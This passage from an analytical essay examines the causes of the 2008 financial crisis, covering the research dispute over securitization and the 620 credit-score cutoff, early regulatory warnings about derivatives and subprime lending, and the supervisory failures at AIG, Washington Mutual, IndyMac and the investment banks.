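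The lender charged little extra for these risks. Low-documentation borrowers paid 0.08 to 0.3 percentage points more interest, and borrowers who came through brokers paid almost nothing extra. The lender sold over 85% of its loans, which may have made it less concerned about pricing their risk.

### The dispute over a credit score of 620

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) used a credit score cutoff to test whether the prospect of selling a loan made lenders less careful. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised against lending to people with scores below 620, and Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted the same cutoff when they bought loans. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619, but the lender could sell the first borrower's loan more easily.

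Among more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, over twice as many low-documentation loans went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but their default rate was higher by about half a percentage point to one point, or 10% to 25% of the 5% average. Fully documented loans showed no such difference around their own cutoff of 600. This seemed to happen because lenders stopped asking questions when they could sell the loan and the buyer would not see the answers.

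Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, objected that the data contained only loans that lenders had sold. Such data cannot show whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above the cutoff, as this invented example illustrates.

| Credit score | Loans made | Loans sold | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 619 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 620 | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The number of sold loans doubles at a credit score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman, whose data also included loans that lenders had kept, found that the total number of loans and the default rate also jumped there, but the share of loans sold did not. They concluded that the cutoff came from the lenders' own procedures. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had required lenders to examine applicants below certain scores more carefully, and widely used software had spread the rule. Defaults were higher just above 620 because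 applicants just below it had gone through a stricter check.

Keys and colleagues answered that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other supplying private investors. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, replied that 18% of the loans in their main sample had moved from one kind of owner to the other. The jump in defaults also appeared among loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had owned, and among loans made in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market. In one lender's data that Keys and colleagues had used, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 points at the cutoff while the default rate rose by 10 points, a very large increase for such a small change in sales to have caused.

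Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, still found an effect in low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman found no meaningful change in that time at a credit score of 620. They have the stronger case about the cutoff, since private investors' demand cannot explain a jump that continued after those investors left the market. Selling loans may still be harmful, but the most famous evidence for that measures something other than the effect of selling.

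### Banks caught with loans they meant to sell

The collapse of the market for resold mortgages in 2007 allowed a better test of how selling loans affected their quality. *Originate-to-Distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2010) compared banks that had made many loans for sale with banks that had made few. When buyers disappeared in the middle of the year, the first group had to keep loans it had planned to sell.

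In the third quarter of 2006, the banks that made the most loans for sale and those that made the fewest were writing off similar shares of their mortgages. By early 2008 the rate had risen fivefold in the first group and two- to threefold in the second. The difference persisted when Purnanandam matched banks by their borrowers' visible risk, the location of the homes, and the banks' size and cost of funds. Banks that lent to sell also varied their interest rates less among similar borrowers, as one would expect if they had learned less about each borrower.

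The loans these banks were left with may have been worse than the ones they had sold, which would exaggerate the effect. But the result does not depend on the 620 cutoff, and it comes from banks that had federal examiners. The effect was strongest at banks with little capital, which suggests that problems with capital rules and lending standards were connected.

### Were supervised lenders any stricter?

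Federal supervision could loosen the rules. Several states had passed laws against predatory lending, or lending on abusive terms. Georgia's law, for example, required lenders to certify that borrowers had received counseling before taking out certain loans. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency exempted the national banks it supervised from such laws. Other lenders in the same states still had to obey them, so national banks could now offer loans that their lightly supervised competitors could not.

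Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) found in *Financial regulation and securitization* that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. The New Republic's *Does Bank Regulation Even Work?* inferred that independent lenders such as Ameriquest had probably screened borrowers better than the big banks and thrifts. The 2009 finding covers only loans that lenders sold to investors, not all the loans they made, so it does not necessarily contradict Demyanyk and Loutskina's. According to Bubb and Kaufman, it also rests on the disputed theory about credit-score cutoffs. The comparison within bank groups is therefore the better guide to the effect of supervision, though it is little help in comparing banks as a whole with independent lenders.

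The Community Reinvestment Act, which some also blame for the boom, covered too few higher-priced loans to have driven it. The Act applies only to banks and encourages them to lend in the areas around their branches, including to poorer borrowers. Loans that banks or their affiliates made to lower-income borrowers or neighborhoods in those areas made up only 6% of higher-priced loans in 2005 and 2006, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Profile of All Higher-Priced Loans, 2005–2006*.

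### House prices and the limits of supervision

Some economists think that all of these explanations miss the main cause, falling house prices. Bubb and Kaufman cite work by Kristopher Gerardi, Adam Shapiro and Paul Willen that supports this view. House price growth collapsed from the spring of 2006, and the average loan made that year defaulted more often than even the riskiest category of loans made in 2004. A shift toward riskier loans cannot explain that, because it would have left the average default rate below that of the riskiest category. On this view, lenders and investors knew roughly what they were buying but were wrong about house prices.

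Falling house prices are a strong explanation of why defaults rose everywhere at once, but they do not explain why one lender's loans failed more often than another's in the same city and year. Risky loan terms also made borrowers more vulnerable to falling prices. A borrower with no down payment and a monthly payment about to rise by a third could avoid default only if house prices kept rising.

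Light supervision did make lending worse, and the best evidence comes from within bank groups. The type of loan mattered about as much. Low-documentation loans were several points worse than others from the same lender, and supervised banks made plenty of them. The incentive to sell loans probably weakened screening too, at supervised banks as well as at mortgage companies. If examiners had watched every mortgage company as closely as they watched banks, they would have stopped some of the worst loans but not the crisis, because nearly 8% of the loans made by banks in the large groups were seriously late within two years.

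## Who warned of the hidden risk before 2008, and why were the warnings discounted?

Several officials and economists saw part of the danger early. One of them, Edward Gramlich, wanted the Federal Reserve to examine mortgage companies owned by bank groups. The oldest of these warnings came 14 years before AIG's rescue and listed the company by name.

### GAO and the insurers' affiliates, 1994

In May 1994, after two years of work, GAO reported to Congress on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or a share price. GAO (1994) identified 15 major American dealers in derivatives traded off exchanges: seven banks, five securities firms and three insurance groups. AIG was the largest of the insurance groups, with contracts on $198.2 billion, though that was under 2% of the total for all 15 dealers. The table shows what federal and state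 rules required of each kind of dealer.

| Dealer | Examinations | Minimum capital | Reports on derivatives | Growth in derivatives, 1990–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | At least once a year | 8% of risk-adjusted exposure | Quarterly | 41% |
| Affiliates of securities firms | None | None | Quarterly, from October 1992 | 77% |
| Affiliates of insurers | None | None | Only as part of the parent's accounts | 100% |

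Insurance officials in Delaware, New Jersey and New York told GAO that their job was to oversee the insurers, not affiliates that dealt in derivatives. Officials in one state believed they had the power to examine such a subsidiary, but they had never done so and would not unless the business had already harmed the insurer.

GAO worried that a few dealers did most of the derivatives business and had large contracts with each other. If one failed suddenly, several markets could seize up at once and insured banks could suffer losses. GAO thought the government would probably step in, possibly at taxpayers' expense, to keep the financial system working rather than to save a dealer for its own sake. Bowsher (1994), the head of GAO, testified in *Financial Derivatives* that there was an "immediate need" to put the securities firms' and insurers' affiliates under a federal regulator.

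Six industry groups opposed the proposal in a joint statement, arguing that it would make derivatives more expensive and harder to get. American Banker's *GAO report says derivatives are risky and need regulating* also reported that SEC chairman Arthur Levitt was not convinced that a new law was needed. GAO's June 1994 statement to Congress, *Financial Derivatives*, pointed out that the leading House bill did not cover the affiliates.

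Six large securities firms then agreed to a voluntary program to share information about their risks with the SEC and the CFTC. The group included no insurers. Two years later, GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) found that the affiliates' business was still growing and still "largely unregulated." GAO eventually closed its main recommendation as "not implemented," explaining that the voluntary program, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe," had removed the urgency.

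GAO had found the legal gap that AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) would later use, but it was looking at different contracts. Most derivatives in 1994 were based on interest rates or currencies, and AIGFP had not yet sold any credit default swaps.

### Born's 75 questions, 1998

On May 7, 1998, the CFTC under Brooksley Born issued a concept release, which an agency uses to seek comments before deciding whether to propose a rule. CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) contained 75 questions and no proposal. It described a market that had more than doubled since the end of 1994, to $28.7 trillion in face value for interest rate and currency contracts alone. It also cited 360 substantial losses that GAO had found among users of derivatives.

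Two of the questions applied closely to AIG. The CFTC asked whether dealers needed minimum capital, and whether credit ratings were enough to assure customers that a dealer could pay. But it suggested that capital requirements "may be unnecessary" because participants were sophisticated and other regulators already covered many of them. The release did not mention credit default swaps or AIG. One of the four commissioners dissented because she thought the CFTC was exploring regulation that might not suit this market.

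Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC replied the same day. In *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998), they expressed "grave concerns," questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction and worried that its action would cast doubt on existing contracts.

Their legal worry was reasonable. Federal law generally banned futures contracts outside an exchange unless they had an exemption. If a court decided that a swap was a futures contract without an exemption, the party losing money on it might refuse to pay. The CFTC had promised to leave existing exemptions in place and to apply any new restrictions only to later contracts. But Born also acknowledged in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998) that some swaps might fall outside the exemptions and break the law. The uncertainty existed before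 the release, which drew attention to it.

Born gave this testimony on July 24, at a House committee hearing on a bill that would have stopped the CFTC from acting. She said her agency had formed no views on new rules. At the same hearing, Greenspan (1998), in *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, supported a "standstill" on CFTC rules. He thought private contracts between professionals needed no regulation beyond supervision of the dealers' soundness under banking or securities law. A dealer owned by an insurance group could fall outside both. The OCC (1998), the bank regulator, saw no need for significant changes and complained that the release "invites uncertainty."

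Born also quoted Greenspan, who had said on the day of the joint statement that the market had grown up in unusually good times and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was "until we have it really tested." The two therefore agreed that the market was untested, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime.

Within two months, in September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly failed. The New York Fed brought together 14 banks and securities firms that put in about $3.6 billion. Congress still temporarily barred the CFTC from writing new rules. The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a letter dated October 13, disagreed that the market needed a new regulatory approach.

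In 1999 a working group of the main financial regulators recommended excluding most of these contracts from the futures law, and Congress did so the next year. According to an account published by the BIS, the group reasoned that professional users did not need the protection that small investors did, and could sue under ordinary contract law if someone cheated them. Even if this is a good answer to fraud, it does not address the risk that a dealer cannot pay, or the harm its failure would do to firms that had no contract with it.

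Born asked useful questions, and reporting rules might have shown how much protection AIG was selling, but nobody knows what rules the CFTC would have written. She did not forecast the crisis, although she is often remembered as having predicted it.

### Gramlich and the economists in Basel

Gramlich raised his proposal privately with Greenspan around 2000. Greenspan told the Wall Street Journal in 2007 that examining so many small lenders would have taken a huge effort, might have found little and could have reduced the supply of subprime credit. Gramlich said he had not pursued the idea after Greenspan opposed it.

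Gramlich was milder in public. In a May 2004 speech, *Subprime Mortgage Lending*, he discussed high delinquency rates and abusive loans but considered the market's growth broadly positive because it let more people buy homes. He was much blunter in a paper for the Federal Reserve's August 2007 conference at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where he wrote that the subprime market was "like a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat." The conference took place almost five months after New Century went bankrupt and days before Gramlich died.

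In *Whither Monetary and Financial Stability?*, presented at Jackson Hole in 2003, Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, warned more broadly that low inflation could hide a dangerous boom. When prices are stable, a central bank has little reason to raise interest rates, so borrowing and asset prices can push each other up for years. They wanted banks to build up capital in good times and central banks to be willing to raise rates even when inflation was low.

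Many central bankers doubted that they could recognize a bubble in time, or stop one without damaging the rest of the economy. They preferred to cut interest rates after it burst. The Basel economists could not say when a crisis would come, since their indicators could signal danger for years before one came, and their theory did not single out subprime mortgages or any particular firm.

Their institution came closer in its annual report of June 2007. It asked who now held the risks that big banks had passed on and whether the new holders could manage them, and concluded, "The honest answer is that we do not know." The run on conduits began less than two months later.

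### Rajan at Jackson Hole, 2005

The 2005 conference honored Greenspan, who was about to retire. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, presented a paper on how finance had changed during Greenspan's time in office. Speaking for himself and not for the IMF, he said these changes had brought new dangers as well as benefits (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*).

His main concern was that investment managers were paid more when they beat their competitors, and an easy way to do that was to take a risk that rarely led to a loss. As an invented example, suppose a manager earns $1 a year for covering a $60 loss that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The deal loses money on average, because the cover costs an average of $1.20 a year. But the manager has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a loss and looking skilled the whole time.

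Rajan gave the example of insurers and pension funds that sold guarantees against companies defaulting, which was close to what AIGFP did. His charts, according to IMF (2015), showed credit default swaps growing from about 5% of banks' lending to the private sector in 2001 to over 30% by the year before the talk. He was also unsure whether banks could supply cash to the markets if such a risk materialized. The banks' refusal to lend to AIG in September 2008 justified that doubt.

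In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine." He argued that private firms had strong reasons to control their own risks, that government rules could weaken this discipline, and that spreading risk more widely had made the financial system less likely to worsen a shock. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the premise of Rajan's paper largely misguided. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke up for Rajan.

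Rajan's warning in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005) was more cautious than its reputation suggests. He wrote that, under some conditions, economies "may be more exposed" to trouble from the financial sector. He thought the probability of a catastrophe had risen but was still small. He also believed that banks kept only a small, volatile part of the risks they created, but they had guaranteed most of the conduits' debt, and some held large amounts of super-senior CDOs.

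### How close the warnings came

| Warning | Mechanism | Place | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1994 | Partly: one dealer's failure hurts the others | Yes: insurers' affiliates, including AIG's | No estimate, but expected a federal rescue | No |
| Born, 1998 | Partly: dealers' capital and reliance on ratings | No | No | No |
| Gramlich, from 2000 | Partly: bad loans from lenders nobody examined | Yes: subprime lenders | No | No |
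| Borio and White, 2003 | Partly: a credit boom despite low inflation | No | No | No |
| Rajan, 2005 | Mostly: hidden risk, then a shortage of cash | Partly: insurers selling guarantees against default | No | No |

None of the five warnings described the whole sequence from falling house prices to collateral calls and a run on short-term debt. An official who had read them all would have known where to look, but not when the trouble would start or how bad it would get.

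### Why officials were not persuaded

Many officials believed that risk had moved to investors able to bear it. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2006 described a growing recognition that this dispersion of credit risk had made banks and the wider financial system more resilient. The argument is sound if the risk has moved. With conduits it had not, and supervisors could have learned this by reading the banks' guarantees, without predicting house prices.

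The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (2011), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, blamed the IMF's failure to identify the risks on groupthink and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Staff hesitated to challenge American and British officials, whose expertise they respected, and some held back views that differed from their managers'. Even the warning from the IMF's chief economist had little effect on its work.

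In *Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz looked for similar habits of thought at the Federal Reserve by analyzing transcripts of the meetings where officials set interest rates. The officials discussed housing, but mainly as something that might slow growth. They rarely connected foreclosures with the securities built from mortgages or the firms that held those securities, and they tended to interpret bad news favorably. The researchers attribute this to macroeconomic theory, which then paid little attention to how finance works. The purpose of the meetings may also explain some of it, because bank supervision was mostly discussed elsewhere.

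Lobbying is a less innocent explanation. The financial industry opposed both GAO's proposal and Born's inquiry. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2009) found that lenders which lobbied on mortgage rules made riskier loans and later had more delinquencies in the areas where they had lent most. This does not prove that lobbying caused the bad loans, since lenders with risky businesses have more reason to lobby. American lobbying also cannot explain policy in other countries. Gensler, a later head of the CFTC, said in a 2010 statement that he knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in almost 30 years. Officials in several countries seem to have shared the belief that professionals could look after themselves, which made the industry's case much easier to accept.

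### Did the people selling mortgage securities know?

If bankers had seen the crash coming and kept quiet, poor incentives would explain more of the crisis than mistaken beliefs would. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) tested this by studying what people in the industry did with their own homes. Their sample included 400 mid-level securitization managers, many of whom would have known early about problems with mortgages. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

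Managers who expected a crash should have sold their homes, moved to cheaper ones or at least avoided buying second homes. On average, the managers studied did none of this more than the other groups. Some were especially eager to buy second or larger homes between 2004 and 2006. People do not treat a family home purely as an investment, and the study did not cover chief executives. But the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the industry knew a crash was coming.

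*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Kristopher Gerardi, Andreas Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) examined what Wall Street analysts wrote at the time. The analysts understood well that falling house prices would cause heavy losses, but they thought a fall was unlikely. The study reproduces these Lehman Brothers forecasts for subprime loans, dated August 2005.

| House prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
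|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The probability-weighted average loss is about 6%. An investor who considered only that average could reasonably buy the safer layers. The scenario in the last row, which Lehman called a "meltdown," assumed a total price fall of only 14%. National house prices had fallen by about 27% by early 2012.

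This evidence suggests that the mortgage business kept growing mainly because of mistaken beliefs rather than deliberate deception. It does not clear everyone who sold bad loans, and it has little bearing on derivatives rules, where the industry had a clear interest and argued its case openly. People who profit from a belief also have little reason to question it, so self-interest can help explain why the mistaken beliefs lasted.

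### Hindsight and false alarms

The warnings that came true are easy to find now, but officials also heard many that did not. In a 2005 paper, Nouriel Roubini, who later became famous for predicting the crisis, and Brad Setser warned that foreign central banks might stop financing America's trade deficit, and that the dollar and the economy could have a hard landing in 2005 or 2006. The dollar rose in 2005 and again during the panic of 2008, when demand for dollars increased.

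Early warnings could be costly to follow even when they were right. The economist Dean Baker argued in August 2002 that American housing was in a bubble. Prices then rose for almost four more years, and even at their lowest point after the crash, they were above their 2002 level without adjusting for inflation. As late as 2003, Karl Case and Robert Shiller, leading experts on housing bubbles, considered a nationwide fall in real house prices unlikely.

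No one has fully counted the warnings from those years that proved false, so no one can calculate how often an official who acted on every warning would have been wrong. It would be unfair to blame supervisors for failing to predict when the crash would come, but GAO's advice did not require a prediction. GAO had asked regulators to keep central records of how much the major dealers owed each other. The regulators replied that they shared information informally and that a useful central record would cost too much.

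Supervisors also had reason to look at the forecasts differently from investors. Lehman's table gives a one-in-five chance of losses above 11%, and a supervisor's job is to ask whether firms would survive such losses. An examiner could have asked how much cash AIG would owe if its credit rating fell and the securities it covered lost a tenth of their value. The contracts contained most of the information needed to answer, and the examiner would not have had to predict when house prices would fall.

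## Was 2008 a failure of the perimeter or of supervision inside it?

The examiners who could have asked that question at AIG worked for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). People still disagree about whether they had the power to act on the answer, and there is a similar disagreement about other firms that failed. The perimeter explanation is that risk built up in firms and contracts that no supervisor had authority over, while the supervision explanation is that supervisors had enough authority and did not use it. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because giving a weak supervisor more firms to watch would achieve little.

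If the perimeter explanation is right, the failures should be concentrated among firms outside the perimeter, and banks with regular examiners should mostly have survived. If the supervision explanation is right, closely examined firms should have failed too, and their examiners should often have known about the problems. Two supervisors applying the same rules to the same bank should also reach different results. It is also possible that the fall in house prices would have ruined these firms under any supervisor, in which case neither explanation matters much.

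### What OTS saw at AIG

OTS supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned a savings bank, which held 0.14% of the group's assets at the end of 2008. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010) gives the agency's own account of its work. Finn ran the regional office that took over AIG's supervision in July 2008, two months before the rescue. The table combines his account with the Congressional Oversight Panel's and the one in the Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*.

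| Date | What OTS did | Situation at AIG |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Told AIG's board that AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) had weak stress tests, records and measurement of credit risk | AIGFP had just stopped covering new subprime CDOs |
| Early 2007 | Recommended that AIGFP recheck its models as subprime lending worsened | The models still showed only a remote chance of loss |
| July 2007 | Judged the swaps' risk too small to measure after a limited review, and put off a fuller one | Goldman's first collateral call came a week later |
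| November 2007 | Heard from Texas about $1 billion of unrealized losses in the bond lending program, and did not follow up | Several banks were demanding collateral |
| March 2008 | Lowered AIG's rating and wrote to its general counsel about its risk management | The auditors had found a material weakness |
| August 2008 | Told the New York Fed it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's cash position | Swap customers had demanded $15.8 billion by the end of June |
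| September 2008 | Began its full review of the swaps | Ten days later AIG asked the Federal Reserve for help |

The 2006 findings were sensible, and the one about stress tests came close to identifying the fault that later ruined AIG. But the examiners had not connected that finding to the swaps. Joseph Gonzales, who had led the examinations, told the Inquiry Commission that OTS did not know about the swaps in the early years, although AIG's annual reports gave their total amount. OTS finished its full review in October 2008, more than a month after the rescue.

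The New York Fed was not responsible for supervising AIG and set up a team to study the company only in August 2008. That month one of its analysts, Kevin Coffey, listed six concerns, including the losses on bond lending, the collateral AIGFP had already paid, and the contracts that would require more collateral if AIG's credit rating fell. His task was easier than the one OTS had faced in 2005, because by August 2008 AIG had reported large losses. Still, OTS told the New York Fed that same month that AIG could raise money "with no problem."

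### Did OTS have the power to stop the swaps?

Finn argued that Congress had designed the law to protect savings banks from their owners, not to keep the owners from taking risks that could hurt themselves. OTS could restrict a parent company's activities if it had reason to believe those activities seriously endangered the savings bank. AIGFP had no dealings with AIG's savings bank, and no one had the authority to regulate credit default swaps. Finn urged Congress to let a future supervisor set capital requirements for affiliates like AIGFP, which implies that he thought OTS had lacked that power.

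This legal argument is serious, but other facts weaken it. OTS had to consult other regulators before examining a company that one of them already covered. AIGFP had no such regulator, so this requirement did not apply, and OTS did examine it. AIG had also guaranteed AIGFP's debts, so large losses at AIGFP could bankrupt AIG, which owned the savings bank.

OTS could act firmly when the savings bank itself was the problem. In June 2007 it took formal action over home loans that an affiliate had arranged for the bank. AIG had to set aside $128 million to help borrowers, a large sum for a bank with little more than $1 billion of assets. But the following month OTS postponed its review of swaps covering more than $500 billion of debt.

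OTS had also asked for a larger role. A European Union directive required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a home-country supervisor for the whole group. OTS worked to persuade European officials that it qualified and promised "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries." The French banking regulator accepted OTS in January 2007. The decision gave OTS no new powers under American law, but according to the Congressional Oversight Panel it exempted AIGFP's London office from most European supervision.

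OTS's leaders later accepted much of the blame. On March 5, 2009, the acting director, Scott Polakoff, interrupted a Senate hearing to say that his agency had "some responsibility and accountability" for AIG, according to LAist. Wutkowski reported in *AIG's regulator says should have stepped in sooner* that Polakoff thought OTS should have told AIG to stop selling swaps and get rid of some it had already sold. Polakoff later said OTS should have done this before December 2005, while former senior officials of the agency said 2004.

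John Reich, who directed OTS until early 2009, told the Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how much AIG might owe on the swaps. He was never sure what authority OTS had over AIGFP. He compared his agency's responsibility for AIG to "a gnat on an elephant" and called the idea that the agency could grow into the job "pie in the sky dreaming."

Polakoff's regret makes sense only if OTS could have changed what AIG did, but Finn and Reich doubted that it could. In none of these accounts did OTS try to limit the swaps and find that the law prevented it. The agency did not understand the business well enough to try, so its lack of clear authority mattered less than it would have with a better supervisor. If it had understood the business, it could at least have lowered AIG's rating earlier, warned the Federal Reserve, or told the Europeans that it could not do what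 it had promised.

### Choosing a supervisor

A bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, and OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the result "a race to the weakest supervisor." Regulators were open about their attitude to regulation. In 2003 the annual report of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) carried a photograph of Reich, then the FDIC's vice chairman, and James Gilleran, then the director of OTS. The Commission describes them and three industry representatives using a chainsaw and pruning shears to cut the "red tape" around a stack of regulations.

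Washington Mutual, the largest savings bank in the country, provided up to 15% of OTS's fee income. Its collapse on September 25, 2008, with about $307 billion in assets, was the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, quotes a witness who found OTS more "light-handed" than other regulators he had known and more willing to let the bank work through its own problems. In May 2007 Reich canceled lunch with a colleague to eat with the chief executive of the bank, which he called "my largest constituent."

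Washington Mutual is the clearest case of failed supervision. It was wholly inside the perimeter, and OTS examiners had been criticizing its lending for years, but their superiors kept giving the bank good ratings and relied on its managers' promises to fix the problems. In 2008 the FDIC, which insured the deposits, pressed for a lower rating, and OTS resisted.

IndyMac, another savings bank that OTS supervised, failed in July 2008 with about $32 billion in assets. The Treasury's inspector general later found that an OTS regional director had let IndyMac count $18 million it received from its parent in May as if the money had arrived by the end of March. This allowed the bank to report that it was "well capitalized" when it had fallen short of that standard, and to keep taking deposits through brokers without special permission.

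Countrywide, the big mortgage lender, did much of its worst lending before it moved to OTS, which it is often said to have sought out as a lenient supervisor. Until March 2007, when it exchanged its national bank charter for a savings bank charter, its supervisors were the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, which were supposed to be tougher. Countrywide and Washington Mutual both specialized in "option" mortgages, on which borrowers could pay so little that their debt grew every month. In 2005, before Countrywide's switch, 68% of the two companies' option mortgages required little or no documentation, according to PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground*.

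It is less clear that AIG was seeking a lenient supervisor. A statement published by NYU Stern says that owning a savings bank allowed AIG to select OTS, and the Inquiry Commission's majority agrees. The Congressional Oversight Panel treats the motive as speculation. AIG had no federal supervisor for the whole group before it opened its savings bank in 2000, so it did not escape a stricter one by coming under OTS. A French decision in January 2007 let OTS take the place of a possible European supervisor, about a year after AIGFP had decided to stop covering subprime debt. European supervision might have limited the swaps if it had begun earlier, but by 2007 it could only have helped AIG prepare for the collateral calls.

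### Two examiners, one bank

Banks that choose their supervisor may differ from other banks in many ways, so their failures do not show how much the supervisor mattered. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks, many of which have a state and a federal supervisor who take turns examining them on a schedule set by law. The bank and the rules stay the same, and neither the bank nor the examiners can choose whose turn it is.

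The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal and colleagues, reports that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge. More banks failed or got into trouble in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

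American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the Federal Reserve made 76% of the downgrades at the state banks it oversaw, and the FDIC made 65% at those it oversaw. State regulators made the rest. They disputed some of the data and complained of bias, because two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System. These objections are a reason to be careful about who was right in a given examination, but they do not explain away the gap between two groups examining the same banks.

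The study is the best evidence that supervision can vary widely inside the perimeter, but it does not show that federal examiners were strict enough. Most of the banks in it were far smaller than Washington Mutual or Citigroup, and tougher ratings might not have saved a giant bank whose risks the examiners did not understand.

### The investment banks' voluntary program

The five largest investment banks, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, joined the SEC's program for parent companies after it began in 2004. The European directive that led the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to seek a larger role at AIG also applied to them, and joining gave them a group supervisor that European regulators would accept. In return, they agreed to undergo inspections, file reports and meet a capital standard that relied partly on their own risk models.

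The Inquiry Commission's majority says that the SEC "could have required more capital and halted risky practices." *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the dissent by commissioners Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, says that no regulator could force these firms to hold more capital or cash. Both statements are partly true. The SEC could set stricter terms for membership in its voluntary program, but a firm could then leave. A firm that left would have lost its accepted supervisor in Europe, so the SEC had more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests, though it hardly tested how much.

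At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion in equity and $383.6 billion in debt, including as much as $70 billion in overnight loans. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, expressed "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks days before Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008.

In September 2008, the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency's staff had known about Bear Stearns's heavy borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities but had not made it reduce them. Bear Stearns had met the capital and cash standards of the SEC's voluntary supervision program, so enforcing those standards more strictly would not have saved it. The New York Times reported in October that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine the investment banks' parent companies, which had more than $4 trillion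 in combined assets. By then, SEC chairman Christopher Cox had closed the program and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

### Citigroup, Wachovia and the European banks

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervised different parts of Citigroup. Its chief executive told the Inquiry Commission that he would not have taken special notice of $40 billion in highly rated mortgage securities. The commission's majority blames the New York Fed and other regulators for failing to restrain the company, which needed government help in November 2008. The same three agencies supervised Wachovia, which nearly failed after a run in September of that year.

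Some of Citigroup's losses came from its promises to buy back about $25 billion of short-term debt issued by CDOs if investors stopped buying it, much as banks had guaranteed their conduits. Examiners could inspect these promises, but the bank had to hold little capital against them. The regulatory perimeter therefore excluded some risks inside supervised banks as well as risks outside them.

Hennessey and colleagues give the strongest evidence against blaming gaps in American regulation. Banks failed or needed rescue in ten European countries, some of which had far stricter supervision than the United States. Ordinary regulated lenders made the bad loans in Britain, Ireland and Spain. The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on American housing in 2007 alone. In October 2008 the Swiss government put 6 billion francs into UBS, and the Swiss central bank agreed to take over up to $60 billion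 of UBS's hard-to-sell assets.

But European rules also had gaps, which banks had used when they guaranteed conduits and bought swaps from AIG. Supervisors could be strict about a bank's ordinary loans while the rules for highly rated securities and off-balance-sheet guarantees were very light.

### A tally of the failures

Hennessey and colleagues count ten large American institutions that failed, nearly failed or changed their legal status in September 2008. The table adds five more from before and after that month. "Full" means a supervisor was responsible for the firm's solvency and had examiners and binding capital rules. "In form" means a supervisor had accepted responsibility for the group but lacked the power, staff or understanding to control its risks. "None" means no supervisor was responsible for the firm's solvency.

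| Firm | Supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IndyMac | Full | The FDIC took it over |
| Countrywide | Full | Bank of America bought it |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Full | The government took control |
| Washington Mutual | Full | The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase |
| Wachovia | Full | Wells Fargo bought it after the FDIC had offered help with a sale |
| Citigroup | Full | The government provided capital and guarantees |
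| Bear Stearns | In form | JPMorgan Chase bought it with $28.2 billion of federal loans |
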